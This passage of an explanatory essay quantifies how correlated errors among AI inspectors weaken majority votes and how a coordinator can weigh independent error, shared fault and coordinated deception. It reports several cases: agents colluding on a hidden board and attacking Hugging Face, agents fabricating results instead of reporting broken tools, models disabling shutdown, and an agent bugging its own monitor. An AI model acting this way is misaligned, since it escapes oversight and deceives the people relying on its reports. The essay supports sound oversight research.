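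## How often learned models deviate together

A coordinator that receives pass, pass, fail needs to know how often A and B are wrong about the same build. Engineers asked this about ordinary software long before it came up for language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system adopts the majority's output. The method relies on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

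In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and all 27 then ran on the same million random inputs.

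Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved versions from both universities, so the students' universities do not explain this, and Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification either. In one case, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a line. However, a common mistake did not always cause simultaneous failures. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which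 made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times, but this fault made more than one version fail at once on only eight inputs. Counting the defects that two sources share therefore does not show how often they will be wrong together.

### Hard inputs

One of Knight and Leveson's hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee built a theory on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. If versions fail independently on any given input, but *p* differs between inputs, then for an input chosen at random:

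P(two versions both fail) = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

Suppose nine builds in ten are so easy that no inspector misjudges them, and on the others each inspector errs independently one time in ten. Each inspector then errs on 1% of all builds. Any given two err together on one build in 1,000, which is ten times the rate a coordinator would get by squaring 1%. All three err together on one build in 10,000, a hundred times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all builds.

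The coordinator cannot see which builds are hard. For the coordinator, an error by A raises the probability of an error by B from 1% to 10%, because the build is then more likely to be hard. The isolated-error assumption can therefore fail even when the sources share no code, evidence or motive.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

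These figures describe which wrong answer the models give when both are wrong, which matters for a vote among many possible answers. The coordinator's sources can only report "pass" or "fail", so it instead needs a figure for how often both are wrong.

The results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reflect both effects. The study tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

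Some of the hardest questions were ambiguous, and others referred to a legal document that the models had not received. Because all the models lacked the document, using different models does not remove this source of error.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors, and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

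effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. All nine chose the same label for 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that this rate would be about 0.02% for independent judges.

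Ambiguity accounts for little of the result. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Agreement can be more reliable on other tasks. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models from different companies judge whether the events in 1,189 prediction-market questions had happened. The models' errors were strongly correlated (0.53 to 0.69), and voting improved on the best single model by only one percentage point. But when all three agreed and were highly confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the others to people.

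The three models read the same search results, which may explain part of the correlation, but Kota did not compare them with models that searched separately. Some evidence about the effect of shared information comes from human forecasters. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analysed a large forecasting tournament in which some participants worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two members of different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no more errors than those with different training. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the teams could have differed in other ways.

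### Noise that averages out, and error that does not

When several agents run on one model, their answers vary because of random sampling. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much this variation helps. They asked 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten and divided it into three parts:

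- the model's average error over all questions,
- the additional error that the model makes on average on this question, and
- the random remainder in a single answer.

The random remainders of two agents in the same team were nearly uncorrelated, so they behaved like Kreps and Wilson's independent trembles. However, they made up only about 9% of the variance in the typical model. The other 91% came from the question-level error, which all copies of the model share.

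Averaging answers removes only the random part of the error. In the median case, teams of thirty copies therefore had errors 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If each model's answers had been centred on the true value for every question, averaging thirty of them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Letting the agents see and discuss one another's answers reduced the spread within a team by 93% but left the question-level error almost unchanged, so a receiver that sees such agents converge has no reason to become more confident. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies, but no mixed team beat copies of the most accurate model. All these models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning modes turned off, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems.

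### Three copies against one checker

Beaumaster and Schrater tested stronger models by having them read the opening rounds of a game of Hanabi and infer which of two hint conventions each player used. The table covers players about whom the transcript contained some evidence.

| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies all wrong | Three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
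| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The error rate fell by about two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, but the rate at which three copies failed together fell by less than half. The errors that disappeared were mostly those that copies made at random. When one sample from Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort to the maximum used 13 times as many tokens but made its copies neither more accurate nor more independent.

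These figures give a rough idea of what agreement among copies is worth. Suppose three copies of a model assert a yes-or-no claim, such as "this build is sound", and a separate checker denies it. Each of the four errs 11% of the time, and the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If all errors are independent, the reports have the following probabilities:

- if the claim is true, 0.89³ × 0.11 = 0.0775
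- if the claim is false, 0.11³ × 0.89 = 0.0012

The claim is then about 98% likely to be true.

To use the measured dependence instead, one needs the probability that all three copies are right. Beaumaster and Schrater do not report it, but their figures place it within a narrow range. Each copy errs on 11% of items, including the 9% that all three get wrong, so each copy errs on a further 2% where at least one of the others is right. Depending on how these remaining errors overlap, all three copies are right on between 85% and 88% of items. With the lower figure, the probabilities become:

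- if the claim is true, 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.0935
- if the claim is false, 0.09 × 0.89 = 0.0801

The claim is now about 54% likely to be true, and using the upper figure changes this by less than one point. A coordinator that assumed independence would estimate a 2% chance of a broken build and merge, while one that used the measured figures would estimate a 46% chance and hold off.

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a message is under one explanation than under another. An assertion by one copy favours the claim by 8 to 1. Three independent assertions would favour it by 530 to 1, but with the measured dependence between copies, three assertions favour it by only 9 or 10 to 1. The checker's denial favours the opposite by 8 to 1, which nearly cancels the three copies' combined evidence.

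Applying these figures to software inspection is only an illustration, because guessing hint conventions is a very different task. The calculation also assumes that a model is as likely to assert a false claim as to deny a true one, and that the checker's errors are unrelated to the copies' errors. If instead the checker is wrong on half the items that all three copies get wrong, and still errs 11% of the time overall, the probability that the claim is true becomes 57% or 58%.

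### Why counting pairs is not enough

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that with three or more sources, how often each pair errs together does not determine how often all of them fail. A developer who records only the figures for pairs therefore lacks a full description of the sources' dependence, and so does a coordinator that relies on those figures. The table shows two ways A, B and C could make mistakes on 1,000 broken builds.

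| Who passes the broken build | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 builds | none |
| A and B only | none | 10 builds |
| A and C only | none | 10 builds |
| B and C only | none | 10 builds |
| A alone | 20 builds | 10 builds |
| B alone | 20 builds | 10 builds |
| C alone | 20 builds | 10 builds |

In both patterns, each inspector passes 30 of the broken builds, and each pair has 10 mistakes in common. But in the first pattern, a broken build never produces pass, pass, fail, so the coordinator can be sure that C raised a false alarm. In the second, 10 in 1,000 broken builds produce it. If one build in ten is broken and C alone raises a false alarm on 1% of sound builds, a build reported as pass, pass, fail in the second pattern has about a 10% chance of being broken. To tell the patterns apart, the coordinator has to record the complete combination of reports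 for each build.

Chen looked for this effect in 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Its predictions matched the observed rate for groups of two but fell further below it as the group grew. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a problem that every model gets wrong.

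The number of total failures may be too high, however. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on these problems, which come from the MATH-500 benchmark, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model in early 2025. The low score suggests that Chen's automatic grading or test settings caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. When an answer key or grader rejects a correct answer, all the models appear to fail together.

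The rate at which all models fail together also depends on the form of the question. When answer options were given, at least one model correctly answered each of 79 difficult science questions. When Chen removed the options and had the models answer in their own words, there were ten questions that no model got right. With four options, a large group will usually include a model that guesses correctly. This lowers the rate of total failure without making the majority any more reliable, so a developer whose inspectors choose between "pass" and "fail" should also count how often the majority is wrong.

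### Does a different model family help?

If A and B run on the same model, an obvious remedy is to replace B's model with one from another developer. Studies disagree about how much this achieves. Three of them compare the correlation of errors within and across model families:

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, several standard benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, a harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
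| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. But Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs, and each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different families.

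Manrique and colleagues report that the models in their legal test resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about errors, because the comparison included correct answers as well as mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, whatever the reasons for their mistakes.

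The differences in the table are also small compared with the correlation that remains between families. Changing the developer seems to remove some of the dependence, but most of it remains.

Gorbett and colleagues go further and call the benefit of mixing families largely illusory. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier. With one type of classifier, the rate was 9.8% for models of the same family and 8.9% for models of different families. With another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%, so the difference changed direction. The rate follows from the two models' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation *r* between their errors:

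P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. The reduction is proportionally small because errors this common often coincide by chance. For two inspectors that each pass only 1% of broken builds, the same change reduces the joint rate from 0.37% to 0.27%, a fall of more than a quarter. Changing model family therefore reduces joint errors by a larger proportion when the sources are accurate, provided it lowers the correlation by the same amount.

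Replacing an exact copy with a different model may reduce shared errors more than the comparison between families suggests. In one of Chen's tests, repeated samples from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. In Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi test, three observers drawn from four different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for three copies of Opus 5.5. The mixed group had the lower rate even though its members were individually less accurate, with an average error rate of 17%.

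### Hard questions or shared defects?

Whether models err together "too often" depends on how often one expects them to. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) compares several baselines for that expectation, using answers from two public leaderboards. The errors look strongly correlated when the baseline accounts only for each model's ability, but much of that correlation disappears when it also accounts for differences in question difficulty.

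This objection has a limit, which the paper recognises: "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when there truly is monoculture". The baseline estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models had learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, they would all fail on questions about it. The baseline would then classify those questions as difficult, and that difficulty would fully account for the shared errors.

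Two of the studies above show how much the measure of difficulty matters. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of sentences. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated difficulty from the models' answers, and found that it explained most of the joint errors. For GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, it explained all of them. Three copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty predicted, which suggests blind spots specific to that model.

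The distinction makes little difference to a coordinator that has to judge a build now. The coordinator does not know whether the build is hard, so it needs the rate at which A and B err together, whatever the cause. If it has a sign of difficulty, such as the size of the code change, it should use the rate for builds of that kind. The distinction matters to a developer considering replacing B's model, because a new model would not have the old one's particular blind spots but would face the same hard builds.

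### Agents that broke the rules together

The models in all of these tests had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so the results do not show how often agents deviate together on purpose. The clearest known case of agents doing so happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

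The incident shows that large numbers of agents can deviate together toward a common aim. It also shows that a design document is not enough for a receiver to conclude that agents are independent. The evaluation's design called for isolated agents, and a coordinator that relied on this would have treated their messages as separate evidence. The deviation was only partial, since about 500 of the agents that used the board did not take part in the attack.

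A base rate is much harder to get from the incident. The 700 participants are not 700 independent cases, because they were in contact with one another. Their share of the total, nearly 60%, gives some idea of how far a deviation can spread once it has started, but not of how often one starts. The incident is a single event, so estimating that rate would also require knowing how many comparable runs had no deviation. Even if there were exactly 1,000 such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.003% to 0.56% per run, a factor of about 200.

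What counts as a comparable run is also unclear. An evaluation that asks agents to break into computers may encourage such behaviour more than a code review does, so the incident may overstate the risk to an ordinary pipeline. On the other hand, every count omits undiscovered joint deviations. The agents also carried out an unauthorised attack, whereas the risk to the coordinator is false reports, and an agent might be willing to do one but not the other.

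In the earlier example, the coordinator should hold a build after pass, pass, fail if the prior probability that A and B are compromised is above about 2.2%. The incident cannot show whether the prior for a particular pipeline is above that threshold, but it does make a prior of zero hard to defend.

### Agents that conceal the same failure

Agents can also give misleading reports without any contact with each other. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool. Agents typically guessed a result, used a different source from the one the user had asked for, or made up a file, without reporting the obstacle. Telling them not to do this reduced it only to a limited extent.

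The paper calls this deception, by analogy with employees who hide failures from their superiors. An agent may also report falsely without intending to deceive, for instance because its training rewarded work that looked finished. Either way, the false report is a response to an obstacle, and several agents can meet the same obstacle at once.

Suppose A and B use the same test tool, which breaks down on 2% of builds, whether or not the build is sound. When it breaks down, each has an independent 50% chance of reporting "pass" without having run the tests. Each therefore sends an unfounded pass on 1% of builds. Both do so on 0.5% of builds, which is 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The coordinator could detect this risk from a log of tool failures.

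The study tested agents one at a time, so it does not provide the joint rate that the coordinator needs. A developer could measure that rate by breaking a tool that several inspectors share and counting how many of them report a pass on the same build.

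## Weighing the three explanations together

After pass, pass, fail, the coordinator can form a belief without first choosing between an independent error, a shared fault and coordinated deception. It can give each explanation a probability, work out how often each would produce these reports, and add up the results.

### The mixture formula

The coordinator first computes a weight for each state of the build:

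W(broken) = P(broken) × Σ P(e) × P(reports | broken, e)

W(sound) = P(sound) × Σ P(e) × P(reports | sound, e)

Here *e* stands for an explanation, and Σ means adding up over all the explanations. The belief is then:

P(broken | reports) = W(broken) / (W(broken) + W(sound))

Statisticians call such a sum a *mixture*. This version assumes that each explanation is as likely for a broken build as for a sound one, but what the sources do under a given explanation may still depend on whether the build is broken.

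*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies a mixture of this kind to police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. In a biased one, perhaps because nobody else fits the description, each witness picks out the suspect 90% of the time either way. If guilt starts at even odds and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Three bring it to about 94%, and further ones lower it because their agreement makes a biased line-up more likely. A cause that was very unlikely beforehand can therefore strongly affect the conclusion when the alternatives explain the reports badly.

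### Pass, pass, fail in full

Suppose one build in ten is broken, as before, but the product is more critical, so merging a broken build now causes a loss of 20 instead of 4. Holding a sound build still causes a loss of 1. If *p* is the probability that the build is broken, the expected loss is 20*p* from merging and 1 − *p* from holding, so the coordinator should merge only if *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Beaumaster and Schrater derive a threshold of the same form for coordinators that act on guesses about their teammates. If a wrong action loses *L* times what a right one gains, the guess must be right with a probability of at least *L* / (1 + *L*), which is 20/21 here.

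Each inspector is wrong about 2% of sound builds and 2% of broken ones. A and B are copies of the same model, and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. The table adds one explanation at a time.

| Explanations included | P(reports, if broken) | P(reports, if sound) | Belief that the build is broken | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0004 | 0.0192 | 0.23% | merge |
| and a shared fault | 0.0098 | 0.0194 | 5.3% | hold |
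| and coordinated deception | 0.0147 | 0.0194 | 7.7% | hold |

If errors are independent, a broken build produces the reports with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, and a sound build produces them with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02.

A and B each still err on 2% of builds, but the shared fault makes them err together on 1%, 25 times as often as if their errors were independent. Both are then right on 97%. The probabilities become 0.01 × 0.98 for a broken build and 0.97 × 0.02 for a sound one.

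Coordinated deception adds a 0.5% chance that A and B are compromised and always report "pass", as in the earlier chance move. Two passes on a broken build now have a probability of 0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.01495, and two passes on a sound one 0.995 × 0.97 + 0.005 = 0.97015. The full calculation is:

P(broken | pass, pass, fail) = (0.1 × 0.01495 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.01495 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.97015 × 0.02) ≈ 7.7%

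The shared fault alone is enough to change the coordinator's action. At the old loss of 4, the threshold would be 20% and it would merge in all three cases.

By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, a joint error rate of 1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, which is within the range measured in studies of language models. Leaving deception aside, the coordinator should hold if the correlation is above about 0.43. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies that judged the same pairs of answers. At that value the belief is 6.0%, so replacing B with another company's best model might not change the decision. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, which would give a belief of 1.0%. But the small models were right on 66% of the pairs and the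 three leading ones on 92%, so a small model might have an error rate above 2%.

It helps to see where the 7.7% comes from. The joint errors of A and B fit a shared fault that strikes on just under 1% of builds, with each inspector otherwise making separate errors on about 1%. A million builds then yield pass, pass, fail this often:

| Explanation | Broken builds | Sound builds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 10 | 17,373 |
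| Shared fault | 965 | 0 |
| Coordinated deception | 490 | 90 |
| Total | 1,465 | 17,463 |

None of the cases caused by the shared fault involve a sound build, because the fault would make A and B both report "fail" on a sound build. Although C's "fail" is false in 92% of all these cases, the coordinator should still hold the build.

### What one more report is worth

Suppose the coordinator can ask a fourth inspector, D, which also errs on 2% of builds but independently of the others. D is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, so a "fail" from D raises the chance of a broken build from 7.7% to about 80%, and a "pass" lowers it to about 0.2%. If the coordinator holds the build without asking D, it loses 0.92 on average, because the build is probably sound. If it asks D and follows the answer, it loses 0.05 on average. Asking D therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.87, which is nearly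 the full loss from delaying a sound build.

A third copy of A's model is worth much less. Suppose it errs on 1% of the sound builds that A and B both judge correctly. If it repeats every false pass that A and B share, a "pass" from it leaves the belief that the build is faulty at 7.8%. If it repeats four out of five of those false passes, a "pass" lowers the belief to 6.3% and a "fail" raises it to 63%. In that case the coordinator holds the build whatever the copy reports, so asking it gains nothing.

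Larger panels show the same diminishing returns. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the last four added only 0.22 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that was worth about 2.6 votes. It concludes that adding a new prompt for a model already in the panel contributes little compared with adding a new model family.

The coordinator can also ask for evidence instead of another verdict. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arrange agents' written reasoning in a tree, find the points where it diverges, and have another model compare the next few steps on each branch. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this method picked the right answer in 65% of cases on one mathematics benchmark and 82% on another. Over all problems, it was about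 three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

The reports might diverge at a single function that A and B consider safe and C reports as crashing. The coordinator would learn more from running that function than from a third copy's opinion of the whole build.

### Why agreement cannot tell a fault from a plot

Suppose the coordinator later learns that the build was broken. Of the 1,465 broken builds in the table, the shared fault accounts for 66% and coordinated deception for 33%. This two-to-one ratio comes entirely from the prior probabilities. A and B were certain to pass the broken build under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and the reports are not evidence for one over the other.

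Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Two explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more of those observations cannot distinguish them. A longer record of passes and fails may not solve it. If the model behind A and B cannot detect a certain type of defect, both agents will pass every build that has it, just as two conspirators would.

A coordinator that leaves out one of the explanations can blame the wrong cause. If it allowed for deception and independent errors but not for shared faults, then on finding the build broken it would put the probability that A and B were compromised at about 93%, even though both inspectors were probably honest.

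Often the coordinator does not learn which builds were broken. Gorbett and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from verdicts alone how often two models both accept a false claim and reject its true opposite. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the two claims would leave every verdict the same but turn the shared error into a shared correct answer.

Without the right answers, we can detect only the errors that make a model contradict itself. If A and B each agree that the build is sound and, when asked separately, also agree that it is broken, both must have made a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues could detect between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors this way. Such contradictions suggest a fault, since a liar would try to be consistent, but their absence does little to distinguish a fault from a lie because a consistent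 fault produces no contradictions either.

Summary measures of agreement can make a panel look more independent even as its widely supported decisions become less accurate. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in which a biased subgroup of a ten-judge panel supported wrong answers. As the share of affected examples rose to 20%, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the usual formula gave 6.0 effective votes instead of 3.4. But only 79% of the decisions that at least three quarters of the judges supported were right, compared with 90% when 5% of examples were affected.

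Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small sample of cases with trusted answers. Their methods need about 100 cases, which is enough to reveal a large correlation. But the coordinator is looking for a rarer event, since 100 broken builds would contain, on average, only one that A and B both passed because of the shared fault.

The trusted answers can also contain the error in question. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the usual correction goes wrong without any sign. It offers a way to estimate this overlap, but every real panel it examined failed the preliminary test of the method's assumptions. In the build example, developers might label a build "sound" because it passed tests that A's model wrote. The labels would then also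 miss any defect that the model cannot detect.

### Evidence that can separate them

The coordinator can decide whether to merge without knowing whether A and B erred or lied, but the developers need to find out afterwards. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or merely confused, and the two cases need very different fixes. Similarly, the developers can repair the model or its inputs if a fault misled A and B, but they need to recheck everything the two have ever passed if A and B conspired.

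One clue is whether the errors serve an aim. The shared fault in the example affects sound and broken builds equally, so nine in ten of the joint errors it causes should be false fails. Conspirators who want merges produce only false passes. A joint false pass therefore favours the plot over this kind of fault by ten to one. It does not favour the plot over a fault that makes the model miss defects but never report ones that aren't there. The developers could test between those two explanations by changing who benefits, for instance by no longer rewarding A and B for merges, and seeing whether the false passes stop.

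*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as coordination by a group of agents that steers a system away from its intended objective. It measures collusion by how far the group's choices reduce the result below what normal operation would achieve. Two agents with a shared fault would also cause such a loss, so the loss alone does not show that the agents intended it. Nakamura and colleagues also have a language model read the agents' conversations. They found that agents often planned in writing to collude but then chose harmless actions. A message in which A and B discuss passing bad builds is good evidence of a plan, but the developers would still have to show that the plan caused the false passes.

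Another clue is whether an error persists when the context changes. *Model Incrimination* proposes that investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible causes, although that reasoning is not always faithful, and then change the environment to test each one. In an example from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a model's rate of whistleblowing dropped from 65% to 0% when the investigators altered the context, which showed that the surveillance described in the original context had triggered it.

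Such tests have cleared models of apparent bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, even when told not to. A closer investigation traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion. The same article reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. Artificial tests are therefore a poor guide to motives, and *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that environments can be contrived in many ways.

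The number of repetitions also matters. Anthropic's CHIVE, a system that explains a model's behaviour by measuring how edits to the prompt change it, measures each edit over 30 responses. That is enough to detect a fall from 65% to 0%. But if A and B err together on 1% of builds, there is a 74% chance that 30 new builds would show no joint error. The developers should therefore rerun the build that A and B got wrong, first with a fresh context, then with different instructions, and then without the files the two share.

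Removing common files also tests whether a shared input caused A's and B's errors. If they stop erring together once each reads its own test log, the shared log was probably the cause. If they still err together, the cause may be the model, the difficulty of the build or their common incentives. Even the innocent causes can be hard to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated grader made largely the same errors. Overly literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training and a reluctance to give top grades could each have contributed, and the data did not show which did.

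The developers can also test A and B by planting a broken build with a new type of defect. If A and B are compromised and always report "pass", both will pass it. If the earlier error was an ordinary shared fault, there is a 1% chance that both will. If both do pass it, the probability of a plot rises from 33% to about 98%. A "fail" from either would rule out the simple plot in the calculation, but not one in which A and B lie only about builds that matter to them.

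How A and B respond to correction is weaker evidence, because a liar who has been caught may retract a false report as readily as an honest inspector would. If they keep reporting "pass" after seeing a test that fails every time, the developers learn more than the developers would from a quick retraction.

### Guessed priors and delayed builds

One objection is that the 0.5% is a guess, because nobody knows the probability of deception. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports two criticisms that support it. The first is that researchers find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so their results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that much of this behaviour has innocent explanations. *Colosseum* illustrates the first criticism. Most of the models it tested showed some tendency to collude when the researchers gave them a secret channel, but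 a code-review pipeline may not have one.

In the example, the guess about the probability of compromise does not affect the action, because the shared fault alone raises the belief above 4.8%. If A and B made only independent errors, the guess would matter, and the coordinator should merge if it is below about 0.84% and hold if it is above. When plausible guesses fall on both sides of that threshold, the coordinator should get another report before choosing.

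The developers can check the guess against A and B's record, as with the earlier threshold of 2.2%. The threshold for how often both pass a broken build, whatever the reason, is now about 0.9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, the developers would need a record of about 335 broken builds, none of which both A and B passed.

The coordinator should suspect C as well as the majority, because otherwise a dishonest C can easily stop sound builds. If there is a 0.5% chance that C is compromised and always reports "fail", the probability of a broken build drops from 7.7% to 6.3%. If the chance that C is compromised in this way is above about 1.4%, the coordinator should merge.

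A more practical objection is that holding every build with these reports would delay about twelve sound builds for each broken one it stopped. At the assumed costs, this is still better than merging them all, but asking a fourth inspector, D, would be better still if one is available. Per million builds, asking D after each contradiction would reduce the sound builds held from 17,463 to about 350, while letting through about 30 of the 1,465 broken ones.

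Telling all the inspectors to distrust one another is a less targeted remedy. Agents whose instructions warned of bad peers reached agreement less often than agents told that everyone was honest. The coordinator can instead allow for deception in its own calculation, without adding a warning to any inspector's prompt.

### Provenance and auditable belief updates

The mixture formula requires the coordinator to know what its sources have in common. A *provenance* record would list, for each report, the model version, its instructions, the files and tool results it used, and any other agents' reports it read. The coordinator could then use the joint error rate for inspectors that have the same things in common.

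Provenance also prevents double counting. Suppose another agent forwards A's "pass" to the coordinator in a summary that does not mention A. If the coordinator treats the summary as a new, independent inspection, its belief that the build is broken falls from 7.7% to 0.2% and it merges, even though the summary contains no new evidence.

The system that Li and colleagues propose would keep such a record for each belief, with five entries:

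- how strongly the agent holds it,
- how uncertain it is,
- a trace of the supporting evidence,
- the reliability of the source, and
- a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

A "cognitive firewall" rejects a large change in a belief if the evidence for it is weak and the vulnerability score is high. When several agents agree, the system multiplies their influence by a number between 0 and 1. This number decreases if the sources are not independent, the evidence is thin, the agreement comes from a single cluster of agents, or the risk of coordination is high.

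For A and B, that would reduce the weight of the second "pass". It would not solve the identification problem, because the risk of coordination is one of the system's inputs, and somebody still has to estimate it using the kinds of evidence described above.

Li and colleagues have tested a prototype of the firewall. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks through an agent's tools or memory, it reduced the success rate from 6.5% to zero without blocking any safe tools. These results are encouraging for attacks on a single agent, but neither test measured whether the system can recognise false agreement among several sources.

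Li and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. An extra layer of beliefs adds complexity and may accumulate errors, especially in short or harmless tasks where agents already do well without it. Filters can block legitimate messages, and similar systems for detecting harmful speech have misclassified dialects. If the beliefs belong to human users, a record of which ones are easy to change threatens their privacy and would help a manipulator. Even a complete record may not settle who is responsible for a harmful decision, since the agent's belief is only one of its causes.

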